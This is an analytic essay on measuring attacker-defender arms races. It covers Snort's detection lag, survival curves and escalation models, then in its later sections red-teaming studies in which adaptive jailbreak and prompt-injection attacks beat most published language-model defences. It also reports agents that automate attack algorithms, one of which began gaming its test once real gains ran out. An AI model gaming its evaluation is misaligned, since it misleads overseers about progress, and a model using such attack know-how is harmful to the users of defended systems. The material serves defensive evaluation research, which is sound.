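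They also report that most releases responded to fairly old attacks, except the releases of day 235 and day 586, which had triggering times of 65 and 59 days. Chance could easily produce both exceptions. Since every honeypot day counted as an attack generation, the formula selected the day with the largest improvement among all those recorded so far. For the release of day 235, there were up to 155 recorded days, and a day picked at random would have been 78 days old on average. For the release of day 586, there were up to 506, and a random pick would be 59 days old or less about 12% of the time. Nine releases had a finite triggering time, so one result like that isn't surprising.

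### Whether 0.01% means a stalemate

Mireles and colleagues conclude from the aggregated impact of 0.01% that Snort and the attackers were in a stalemate, each cancelling the other's gains. The figure doesn't show this. With the signs corrected, aggregated impact is half the total change divided by the number of time steps. Over the 1,029 days of honeypot recordings, 0.01% therefore corresponds to a total change of about

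$$2 \times 1{,}029 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.21,$$

or 21 percentage points. This is more than twice the average detection rate of 8.11%. Because the published figure is rounded, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 31 points.

The 21-point total doesn't show that Snort improved by that much either. In a complete record, the sum of the daily changes depends only on the first and last days. Detection typically moved by up to 10 points from one day to the next, so one odd day at the end could account for half the rise. Gaps in the recordings add more uncertainty, because the changes across them are missing from the sum. It would have been better to compare average detection over the first hundred days with the average over the last hundred.

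The formula as printed counts losses as gains, but the researchers presumably used the right signs in their calculation. If the daily swings averaged even 1 point, the printed formula would have given 0.5%, which is 50 times the reported value.

The defender can have caused few of these swings, since Snort changed only 17 times in 1,294 days. On nearly all the other days, only the incoming traffic changed, perhaps because different attackers happened to be active. Mireles and colleagues judge the defender's agility to be "comparable to the attacker's" on this traffic, but they assumed the attackers' pace rather than measuring it.

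### Three contests

The contest figures look more concrete, but the dates behind them don't quite fit. Mireles and colleagues assign the times of 49, 441 and 69 days to the three contests. Their list of release dates suggests that they actually counted from the Snort release in force at each contest:

| Contest | Day of contest | Release in force since | Reported time | Implied day of effective release | Days after contest |
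|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 238 | 235 | 49 | 284 | 46 |
| 2014 | 609 | 586 | 441 | 1,027 | 418 |
| 2015 | 973 | 958 | 69 | 1,027 | 54 |

(Day 958 is an inference. The paper gives the 2015 contest as day 973 in most places but as day 958 next to the 69-day figure.)

If this reconstruction is right, a single release on day 1,027 ended both the second and third waits, so the study contains two effective releases, not three independent responses.

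The 441-day wait may reflect an early improvement rather than slow work by Snort's developers. The release of day 208 had already sharply improved detection of the 2014 attacks, 401 days before that contest, so a later release had a higher score to beat.

Mireles and colleagues read the early improvement as a sign that Snort can be proactive. They suggest that its developers may have seen a demonstration of an exploit (a working attack on a specific flaw) and prepared for it before attackers adopted it. A simpler explanation, which their own analysis of the alerts supports, is that the 2014 contestants mostly attacked protocols that Snort already handled well, such as the one used for web pages. The organisers of such contests usually supply the software that teams attack, so the difference between years may reflect the organisers' choices more than anyone's response to Snort. Every release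 did worst in 2015, and the researchers conclude that the attackers had outmanoeuvred Snort's developers, but a different set of targets could have had the same effect.

They also conclude that Snort was less responsive to human attackers in the contests than to the mostly automated attacks on the honeypots. This looks doubtful when each contest's waiting time is divided by the interval to the next release. The ratio is 1 for 2013 and 441/99, or about 4.5, for 2014. For 2015 it is also 1 if no release came out between days 958 and 1,027. The average is then about 2, lower than the honeypots' 3. Three contests are too few to be confident in either ranking.

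### The lag of 1.14 years

The defender's lag, by the averaged definition, is the smallest attack age at which average detection reaches the threshold. Snort's average detection of age-zero attacks in the contests was 17.67%, above the 12% threshold, so its lag by that definition is zero. The 1.14 years is instead the attack age at which the average *falls below* 12%.

Testing a defence against newer and newer attacks should produce a fall like this, so the figure may be closer to the attacker's lag. If so, a Snort release stayed above the threshold against attacks from more than a year later, which is good for the defender.

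Either way, very little data supports the figure. The contests took place on days 238, 609 and 973 of a 1,294-day record, and 1.14 years is about 416 days. The record doesn't reach 416 days back from the first contest or 416 days forward from the last, so at most two contests can contribute to the average at that point in either direction. The result also depends on the 12% threshold, and Mireles and colleagues don't explain why they chose it. At 18%, same-day detection would already have been too low, and the lag would no longer be zero.

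The researchers are more cautious about lag in their limitations section, where they say it is the one metric their data did not validate. They also call both sets of recordings "not ideal", since the honeypots captured only shallow attacks and the contests left long gaps. They add that an apparent trigger may not be a cause, and that the 14 metrics may not cover every important aspect of agility.

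### Why Snort missed attacks

A defence can have a low detection rate without being out of date. In a follow-up from the same group, *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives*, Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues (2019) ran Snort with its default rules on recorded attacks from a university test network. They then investigated four attacks that Snort should have caught but missed.

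One of these used a well-known Windows file-sharing flaw from 2008. Snort had several rules for that flaw, but none of them fired, while the rival system Suricata detected the attack. Another was a malicious PDF. A different supplier's rule set had a rule for it, but Snort's default set did not. So neither attack was missed because it was too new for anyone to have written a rule. Effective generation time can't distinguish these failures from a real delay, because it only records that the next release did no better.

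Snort's detection rate for the third attack, on a database, depends on what counts as a detection. Snort raised alerts on 4 of 62 malicious instances, and those alerts reported only that some pieces of traffic were unusually small. The rate is 6% if any alert counts and zero if the alert has to describe the attack. Mireles and colleagues calculated their rates from logged alerts without stating which rule they followed.

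Rule changes also don't necessarily follow from attackers' moves. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 changes to existing rules in the official Snort set. Of these, 30% made a rule more specific, 24% made one more general and 30% fixed bugs. None incorporated new intelligence about threats. New rules usually do respond to new threats, but most never get used. At the security company whose records Vermeer and colleagues studied, about 85% of all rules never raised an alert. An update can therefore add many rules without changing the detection rate.

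### Later measurements

The framework has had little visible use since 2019. Shouhuai Xu, who supervised the original work, told Nextgov/FCW that attackers were more agile than defenders "in many cases", a stronger claim than the paper makes about the honeypots. In the same article, an official at the Army Research Office hoped that the framework would reach U.S. Cyber Command or another part of the Defense Department within three to five years. In the talk *SARR*, Xu (2021) placed agility in a broader scheme alongside security, resilience and risk. The talk repeated the Snort findings without new data and called the current understanding of agility metrics "superficial".

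Later researchers have measured Snort's delays more directly by dating individual rules instead of software releases. In the replay by Pauley and colleagues, the rule came before the first recorded attack for 56% of the 63 flaws. They also counted every attack separately, and a rule already existed for 95% of the roughly 146,000 attacks. The second figure is higher because attackers keep using a flaw for months or years after the first attempt. The 56% shows how often Snort's rule writers beat the attackers, while the 95% comes closer to measuring how well Snort protects its users. It overstates that protection if users don't install each rule on the day it comes out, and heavily attacked flaws dominate it.

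Pauley and colleagues also found a likely reason for the delays. Many rules appeared within ten days after a flaw became public, but only 8 of the 63 appeared beforehand, and people affiliated with the rule supplier had discovered 5 of those 8 flaws. Rule writers seem to have worked quickly once they knew about a flaw, so warning them earlier might help more than having them work faster. The timing also suggests that the announcement of a flaw, rather than an attack, usually prompted a new rule.

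Recent evidence for other detection products shows a longer wait. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 flaws with public exploit code and looked for detection rules in three widely used formats. These rules search a company's logs rather than its live traffic. The study found rules for 37 of the flaws. For 33 of these, the exploit code had come first, by a median of 22 days. The other eight flaws had no rule. If we count their waits as infinite and include the four flaws whose exploit code did not come first, the median for all 45 is at least 22 days.

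These waits start when exploit code is published, not when it is first used in an attack. The sample may also make defenders look better than they are, because 33 of the 45 flaws came from a collection of attack recordings published by Splunk, a company that writes such rules. Shoaib and colleagues built a program that generates rules directly from exploit code. Its rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, but a rule matched the exploit itself for only 12 of them. The other matches showed only that someone had contacted the vulnerable part of the system, which an analyst would still have to investigate.

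## Telling a real arms race from chance and missing data

Some waits are still unfinished when a record ends, as with the eight software flaws for which Shoaib and colleagues found no detection rule. Leaving these waits out biases the average. Scores can also rise and fall by chance as they would in an arms race, even when neither side changes. Before calling a contest an arms race, an analyst has to account for unfinished waits, test any trend against chance and look for other causes.

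### Defences that nobody has broken yet

A waiting time is right-censored if the record ends before the event happens, so only its minimum length is known. Suppose a company introduces five defences. Attackers break three, after 10, 30 and 60 days. The other two are still unbroken when the record ends, one after 20 days in use and the other after 90.

The three broken defences lasted 33 days on average, but this is too low because it leaves out the two unbroken defences, including the one that lasted longest. Counting those two as broken on the last day of the record gives an average of 42 days, which is still too low because neither had broken by then.

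Leaving out unbroken defences can even create a false trend. If half of all defences last 10 days and half last 100, those introduced more than 100 days before the end of the record last 55 days on average. Attackers have had time to break only the weaker half of those introduced 50 days before the end, so the average for broken defences is 10 days. Attackers would seem to have become more than five times faster, although their speed had not changed.

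The usual remedy is a survival curve, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier described in 1958. For each day on which attackers break a defence, one takes the share of defences under observation that survive the day, and multiplies these shares together:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of defences under observation just before day $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number that attackers break that day. An unbroken defence counts towards $n_i$ until its record ends.

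| Day | Event | Under observation | Share surviving | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | defence broken | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 20 | record ends | 4 | – | 0.80 |
| 30 | defence broken | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 60 | defence broken | 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 90 | record ends | 1 | – | 0.27 |

The curve first falls below one half on day 60, so the median defence lasts 60 days. The median for the three broken defences alone is only 30 days. The curve never reaches zero, so it doesn't give a full average, but the area under it up to day 90 gives an average of 50 days survived within that period. With only five cases, the standard error of the 0.53 is about 0.25.

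The method assumes that when a record ends is unrelated to how soon attackers would have succeeded. The assumption fails if the company withdrew the second defence on day 20 because attackers were about to break it. If attackers had broken it on day 21, the median would have been 30 days instead of 60.

Some effective generation times are infinite only because the record is too short. These are censored in the same way, so in a survival curve each is treated as longer than the time observed.

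### Testing whether the race is speeding up

One test for acceleration uses the progress curve, a tool from manufacturing that describes how production gets faster with experience. Applied to a series of events such as attacks or new versions, it is

$$\tau_n = \tau_1 n^{-b},$$

where $\tau_n$ is the $n$-th interval between events. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $-b$. If $b$ is positive, the intervals shrink. With a first interval of 64 days, the curve gives:

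| $b$ | 1st interval | 4th | 16th | 64th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The attacker's two generation times in the worked example, 4 and 2, give $b = 1$, but a line fits any two points perfectly.

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) fitted the curve to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*. For each province, they measured the intervals between fatal days, defined as days on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier. The values of $b$ were scattered around 0.5, with a few above 1. The published version, *Pattern in escalations in insurgent and terrorist activity*, also covers terrorist groups worldwide. According to *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), Johnson's group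 later reported similar scaling for other human confrontations.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve by imagining that the insurgents have a lead $R$ over the military, which a coin toss raises or lowers by one after each fatal day. After $n$ tosses, the typical size of the lead is $\sqrt{n}$. If the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, the intervals shrink as $n^{-0.5}$, so $b = 0.5$. If the military never adapts, the lead grows at every step and $b = 1$. If the military counters every advance almost at once, $b$ is close to 0.

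In this model pure chance produces a $b$ of 0.5, so that value is not evidence that insurgents were learning. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is the same whether the lead comes from luck or clever tactics. The $\sqrt{n}$ is also an average over many series of tosses, but each province supplies only one series.

Sampling error can also produce an apparent trend. If attacks come at random at a constant average rate, the true $b$ is 0, but a $b$ fitted to 20 intervals has a standard error of about 0.36, so a value of 0.5 would not be unusual. With 200 intervals, the standard error falls to about 0.1. An analyst who doesn't want to assume a particular kind of randomness can shuffle the intervals many times, refit the curve each time and count how often $b$ is at least as large as in the real order. This test also needs a reasonable amount of data, because with four intervals,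 even a sequence in which each is shorter than the last has a 1 in 24 chance of appearing in a random shuffle.

Johnson and colleagues' most striking result was a close relation between the two fitted values, $b = 0.91\log_{10}\tau_1 - 1.25$. They used it to predict later fatal days in a province from its first interval alone, and even the worst predictions had the right order of magnitude. But $b$ and $\tau_1$ come from the same fitted line, and an error that makes the line steeper also raises its left-hand end, so the two values rise together even if the data are noise. The relation means that all the curves pass through a single point, with an interval of about 24 days around the 12th or 13th fatal day. Provinces with similar typical intervals and random slopes could produce much the same pattern, and fairly good predictions.

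The choice of data also favours acceleration. Only about half of the provinces had enough fatal days to fit. Johnson and colleagues interpret the others as places where the military was ahead, but leaving them out removes provinces where attacks slowed down early. In Iraq, where intervals later lengthened, they fitted only the data up to the lowest running average. Stopping a record at its fastest point can make even a random series seem to accelerate, although they report that the exact cutoff made little difference. The fit also leaves out the time since the last fatal day, which is a censored interval, so $b$ would stay the same even if attacks stopped altogether.

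### Acceleration without an opponent

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not be a response to an opponent. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, attribute it to the group's growth. In their model, each cell attacks at a steady pace, and each attack attracts recruits who form new cells. If one cell attacks every 60 days and each attack adds another cell, the average interval falls from 60 days to 30, then 20, then 15. This gives $b = 1$, even though no cell attacks any faster and the model deliberately leaves out the state's response.

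Clauset and Gleditsch's records of nearly 400 terrorist groups from 1968 to 2008 show that attacks became more frequent as groups gained experience, but not more deadly. A count of attacks on a company could likewise rise because more people are attacking it with the same methods. Clauset and Gleditsch expected the need for labour to limit cyber terrorism too, though perhaps much less than it limits conventional terrorism.

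The simple growth model fixes $b$ at 1, as *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* points out, while the coin-toss model allows a range of values. Finding many provinces with values well below 1 would be evidence against simple growth, but a single province with 20 intervals provides too little data to decide between the two models.

*Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) fits the same curve to drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, whose targets had no air defences and could do little to stop a strike directly. It attributes escalation to growing resources. The curve can therefore fit well even when only one side can change much. The paper also recalculates $b$ over a moving window of 50 attacks, which shows changes of pace that a single value for the whole record would hide.

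### Would a fixed attacker look the same?

In a laboratory race, researchers know every move and can work out what the scores would look like if neither side adapted. *Peer Pressure* includes a test of this kind. Over 36 rounds, one language model submitted changes to a web application and another reviewed them. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each model kept a library of lessons from earlier rounds. In 20 rounds the change contained a real weakness, and the reviewer missed nine of these:

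| Rounds | Weaknesses submitted | Missed by the reviewer | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7–12 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 13–18 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 19–24 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 25–30 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 31–36 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

An attacker who never adapts and always has a 45% chance of success could easily produce the same range, so the range alone doesn't show that the reviewer learned, the attacker found an answer and the reviewer then won. Such an attacker would score 0 out of 3 in the last window 17% of the time, and in at least one of the six windows 64% of the time. *Peer Pressure* also groups the rounds into three blocks of twelve, with rates of 0.33, 0.71 and 0.29. In simulations, a fixed attacker produced at least as wide a spread in 28% of runs.

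The models may still have adapted, because so few rounds were unlikely to show it. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the evasion rate from 60% to 30% would require about 42 weaknesses in each window, instead of two to four.

The timing of the attacker's changes is weak evidence for the same reason. The attacker discarded failed lessons in rounds 8 and 10, both in the window where the reviewer did best up to that point. If two events fall at random among six windows, the chance that both land in the same window is 1 in 6. The chance would be 1 in 36 if that particular window had been picked in advance, but nobody had done so.

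### Holding one side still

The main experiment in *Peer Pressure* trains the models' weights over 1,000 steps, and its evidence is much stronger. It tests each side against the opponent from the start of training as well as the current one:

| Test | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's evasion rate against the first reviewer | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Reviewer's balanced accuracy against the first attacker | 62% | 89% |

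Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed changes the reviewer catches and the share of harmless changes it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The attacker's evasion rate against the current reviewer averaged 0.14 and showed no significant trend. Both sides therefore improved while this rate stayed flat, as in the Red Queen's race.

To check whether the two sides were also responding to each other, *Peer Pressure* measures how much one side's last strategy helps predict the other's next one, beyond what the other's own last strategy predicts. The result was 0.24. The researchers then shifted one side's sequence of strategies by a random number of steps, which preserves the patterns within each side but breaks the match in time. Over 1,000 such shifts, the average fell to 0.03. There was no measurable link when one side was frozen. The measure can't rule out that both sides were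 following a shared trend in the training tasks, so *Peer Pressure* treats it as secondary evidence.

A similar experiment trained one model to rewrite harmful requests and a guard model to block them. The final guard let through 5.1% of attacks from the attacker a quarter of the way through training, 6.4% from the halfway version and 9.3% from the final one. Later attackers were harder to stop, which fits escalation better than cycling. Against a guard that took no part in the training, the attacker's success rate rose from 12.4% at the start to 27.8% at the end. This makes it unlikely that the attacker had only learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the guard it trained against.

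Apparent cycles should also be compared with what chance would produce. Two reviewers are hard to rank if each does better than the other against some attacker. *Peer Pressure* has 15 possible pairs of saved reviewers, and measurement noise alone would make about 14 of them hard to rank, so it doesn't use that count. Chance also produces rock-paper-scissors cycles. If every contest were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form one. The 77% reduction in cycles that Kumar and colleagues found in Core War is more informative than a raw count because it compares two training methods under the same rules.

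### Repeating the whole race

Researchers can repeat a contest in the laboratory, which they can't do with a real one. Shen and colleagues matched the same attacker and defence three times, for 30 rounds each, and the attacker succeeded in 20%, 0% and 20% of rounds. If the attacker had a fixed 13% chance of success in every round, at least one of the three runs would have no successes only about 4% of the time. The rounds within a run are therefore probably not independent, which is plausible because the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds. It is safer to treat the results as three observations than as 90.

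Attack success rates can also change because of the target model, which is part of neither the attack nor the defence. In the same study, one pairing of attacker and defence gave a success rate of zero on one target model and 70% on another. If a company replaced the model behind its filter halfway through the recorded period, a resulting jump in the success rate could look like a breakthrough by the attacker.

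Kumar and colleagues ran 96 races, each starting from a different human-written program, and tested every champion against the same 317 human-written programs. Training against a single opponent had produced narrow specialists, but over the rounds of these longer races, champions on average beat or tied a growing share of the 317, even when each program trained against only the previous champion.

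Champions also changed their behaviour less and less from round to round. The design accounts for part of this decline, so the decline alone doesn't show that the race is settling down. When each new program faces all previous champions, the latest champion makes up half of the opposition in the second round and a tenth in the tenth, so each new program has less that is new to adapt to.

Programs from different races came to behave more alike, although the effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers pooled many runs. The programs' source code stayed as varied as before. Someone who counts generations by differences in code may therefore mistake two versions of the same strategy for separate inventions.

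### When nothing dies, nothing is selected

Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, studied adaptation by survival. Luo released variants of an experimental malicious program onto copies of the same virtual machine, on a network with no outside connection, and recorded which ones the defences removed. Three of the four generations show how the result depends on the defence:

| Generation | Defence | Tested | Survived |
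|---|---|---|---|
| First | Known signatures and rules | 12 combinations of variant and defence level | All 12 |
| Second | Regular patrols and a sweep after 300 seconds | 9 variants, 3 runs each | None |
| Fourth | Regular patrols and a sweep after 480 seconds | 8 variants, 3 runs each | 5 of 24 runs |

The first defence raised no alerts and removed nothing, so no variant had an advantage. Luo concludes that a defence which removes nothing produces no adaptation. The second defence removed everything, so again no variant had an advantage, and Luo then adjusted the selection pressure.

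In the fourth generation, one variant survived all three runs and another survived two. If all eight variants had been equally likely to survive, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance of just two variants accounting for all five survivals, so the variants probably differed. The improvement since the second generation is harder to interpret, because the sweep came three minutes later than it had then. The unmodified control variant still died in all three runs.

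Luo's conclusion about defences that remove nothing follows partly from the design, in which only survival counts. Human attackers can also respond to lost income or failed attempts. Spam filters don't remove any spammers, yet spammers have rewritten their messages to get past them.

The survival times in *Whetstones* are also censored. Each run in the fourth generation lasted 600 seconds, and Luo records survivors' times as 600 seconds. The median of 600 seconds for the variant that survived two runs out of three therefore means "more than 600". Each run had only one sweep, at 480 seconds, so survivors were observed for only two minutes after it.

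## Adaptive attacks on machine-learning defences

Many defences are now trained models, such as classifiers that flag malicious messages. A model like this may do very well on attacks that resemble its training examples but badly on others, and anyone who can query it can search for attacks it handles badly.

Suppose an attacker can use any attack from a set $\mathcal{A}$, which includes all the old ones. The defence is then only as good as its worst result:

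$$D^{*} = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} D(A).$$

A static evaluation averages $D(A)$ over a few attacks chosen in advance. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so the static score is at least as high as $D^{*}$ and usually higher. Training the defence on those attacks raises the static score but may leave $D^{*}$ unchanged. An adaptive evaluation searches for the minimum. The search may miss the minimum, so its result is also an upper bound on $D^{*}$, but usually a much tighter one.

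Researchers first learned from image classifiers that a defence can stop standard attacks and still fail against one written for it. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these changes using the gradient, which shows how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Some defences distort the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Standard attacks then fail and the defence scores well, but an attack designed for that defence can still find the misleading images.

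In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the nine defences they examined from a leading machine-learning conference. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts seven as broken, while *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts eight. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

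### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models have to stop two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 well-known defences against these attacks. The makers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

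Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. One followed gradients, and another was a language model that learned by reinforcement which attempts worked. The third was an automated search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attempts. The fourth was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. All four repeatedly propose attacks, score them and revise the best ones. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed, so no defence faced all four.

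Spotlighting, which marks trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompt designed to prevent jailbreaks, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The main exception was PIGuard, a filter that screens what the model reads, against which they succeeded 71% of the time.

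Part of each low starting figure was due to the underlying model. The 1% for Spotlighting comes from a test in which it protected Meta-SecAlign, which let through only 5% of the same fixed attacks without Spotlighting. To isolate the effect of a defence, one has to compare the same model with and without it. The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro allow this for seven defences:

| Defence | Fixed attacks: success rate | Adaptive attacks: success rate | Fixed attacks stopped | Adaptive attacks stopped | User tasks completed |
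|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | – | – | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 7% | 1% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 30% | 5% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 13% | 6% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 7% | 10% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 100% | 11% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 100% | 29% | 39% |

The "stopped" columns give the share of attacks that would have succeeded without the defence but failed with it. (The adaptive figure for Protect AI leaves out some attacks that its filter made impossible, so it may slightly understate its performance.) MELON and PIGuard have perfect scores in the static test but stop only 11% and 29% of adaptive attacks, and PIGuard also nearly halves the number of tasks the agent completes for its user. The static test's ranking is also wrong. Model Armor scores no better than Spotlighting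 in that test but stops about ten times as many adaptive attacks. The tests used 80 cases, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Measuring only the percentage-point drop in attack success would have hidden the problem with PIGuard. The drop is 30 points for fixed attacks and 29 for adaptive ones, which makes the static test look accurate. But only 30% of the fixed attacks succeeded without a defence, so no defence could have lowered their success rate by more than 30 points.

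Sometimes a static test can't distinguish between defences. None of the fixed attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so every defence added to it got a perfect score. The automated search succeeded in 75% of cases against the bare model and in 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting helped on this model, and the figure of more than 95% doesn't hold for every model. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini too.

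The results for MELON show how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON concludes that the instruction came from the material rather than the user. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, fixed attacks succeeded 23% of the time. A search that could query the protected system, but had no information about MELON, raised this by 53 points to 76%. Full knowledge of the paper and the code added another 19 points, bringing the success rate to 95%. The 95% figure is more relevant for a defence whose design is public.

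### Queries, crowds and single attackers

Nasr and colleagues also report how many queries the search needed before its first success. This works like a generation time for the attacker, measured in attempts instead of days. On Gemini 2.5 Pro the median was 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

These medians exclude cases in which the search found nothing within 800 queries. For Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the reported median is 73.5 queries, but the search succeeded in only 47% of cases. If the failures count as taking more than 800 queries, as in a survival curve, the median is above 800.

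As a group, people did better than the search. On the 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each, a group success rate of 100%. But a crowd is hard to compare with a single run of a program. Even if each participant had only a 10% chance of breaking a given combination, 44 working independently would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best broke 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. The 100% figure is still more realistic for a popular service, because a defender on the open internet does face a crowd.

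Success rates per submission are less useful. In 17 of 30 combinations of defence and model, a larger share of participants' submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the share rose from 29% to 44%. Spotlighting probably did not make attacks easier. The competition rewarded the shortest working attack, so participants who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and the success rate depends heavily on how many did so.

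### How long the defences lasted

The reference list in the paper by Nasr and colleagues gives approximate publication dates for the 12 defences. The last column shows the number of months from each date to October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues published their attacks.

| Defence | Published | Months until October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | February 2024 | 20 |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | 19 |
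| Circuit Breakers | 2024 | 10–21 |
| Protect AI | 2024 | 10–21 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | October 2024 | 12 |
| RPO | November 2024 | 11 |
| PromptGuard | April 2025 | 6 |
| Data Sentinel | May 2025 | 5 |
| Meta-SecAlign | July 2025 | 3 |
| PIGuard | July 2025 | 3 |
| MELON | 2025 | 0–9 |
| Model Armor | 2025 | 0–9 |

For the eight defences with a known publication month, the median time from a defence's publication to the published attack on it is 8.5 months. This doesn't measure how hard they were to break. One team published all the attacks together, so the intervals differ only in when each defence came out. Spotlighting has an interval of 19 months, although the search typically needed 14 queries to get past it on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

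If the publication dates are right, the intervals are upper limits on how long each defence took to break, because a team has to find an attack before publishing it, and someone else may have found one sooner. Nasr and colleagues cite two earlier papers that report breaking language-model defences, one from August 2024 on jailbreaks that people carried out over several messages and one from March 2025 on adaptive prompt injections. Any defence already broken in those papers lasted for less time than the interval in the table.

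Errors in the dates can also make the intervals too short. Some defences are dated by a conference or a later version of the paper, which may come months after the defence first appeared online. Dating attacks by conference would instead lengthen the intervals. Yang and colleagues list the paper by Nasr and colleagues under a 2026 conference, and using that date would add at least three months to every interval.

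Breaks also tend to come in batches. As Carlini and colleagues explain, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers look for weaknesses that many defences share. Even a weak defence may therefore go unbroken until the next such paper appears. If these papers came out every two years and new defences appeared at a steady rate, the average defence would last a year, even if each one took only an afternoon to break.

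Other defences remain unbroken because nobody can run them, so an unbroken defence isn't necessarily strong. To build a collection of image defences for testing, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code, but got the code from only 46 to work. Most of the rest failed because they relied on outdated software or lacked instructions.

### Automated attack research

Automation could shorten the wait for an expert willing to attack a defence. Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the code of 75 image defences and asked them to write attacks. An attack succeeded if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Of the 51 defences with real research code, the best agent broke 11, or just over 21%, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. It broke none of the 16 that used the first version of the TensorFlow library, so its rate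 on the other 35 was 31%.

The remaining 24 defences were simplified versions written as exercises for students. The same agent broke 13 of them, and an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Running the agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A defender could therefore afford to test every new defence this way before releasing it, but because the agents were so weak, their failure to break a defence would have been little reassurance that it was secure.

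A year later, *Claudini* (2026) used agents to improve the algorithms that generate attacks. The agents started with more than 30 published algorithms and repeatedly wrote and tested new versions, with 100 experiments in a typical run. The best results on new test cases were:

| Target | Best earlier algorithm | Best agent-written algorithm | Test cases | Computation per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
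| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter | 47.5% | 80% | 40 | 3 × 10¹⁷ operations |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 82% | 100% | 50 | 10¹⁸ operations |

The old and new algorithms had the same computing budget on each target, so the gains come from better algorithms, not longer attacks. The agents had developed the algorithms in the second row on other models and for a different task, so they are unlikely to have found only a quirk of Meta-SecAlign. However, the algorithms need access to a model's internal calculations, so an outsider couldn't run them directly on a model whose owner keeps those private.

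Counting every version as a generation would greatly overstate the pace, because most versions only adjusted the settings of an earlier design. Of the 14 designs that *Claudini* lists from one run, four set a new record. In another run, the agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the test, for instance by trying many random starting points. Its score on the training case improved sharply, but its results on new cases did not.

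The agents also depended on earlier human work. They mostly combined published ideas, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new method. When the agent using Claude Opus 4.6 started with one old algorithm instead of the full collection, its remaining error was about 18 times as large. This kind of automation makes it faster to exploit published research, but may do less to speed up the discovery of new kinds of attack.

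Automation lets defenders test against new attacks sooner. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that test suites usually add a new jailbreak weeks or months after its publication, because an engineer has to rebuild it by hand. The paper's system turned 30 jailbreak papers into working tests in an average of 28.2 minutes each. This removes one source of lag, but the tests are still static until somebody adapts them to the defence being tested.

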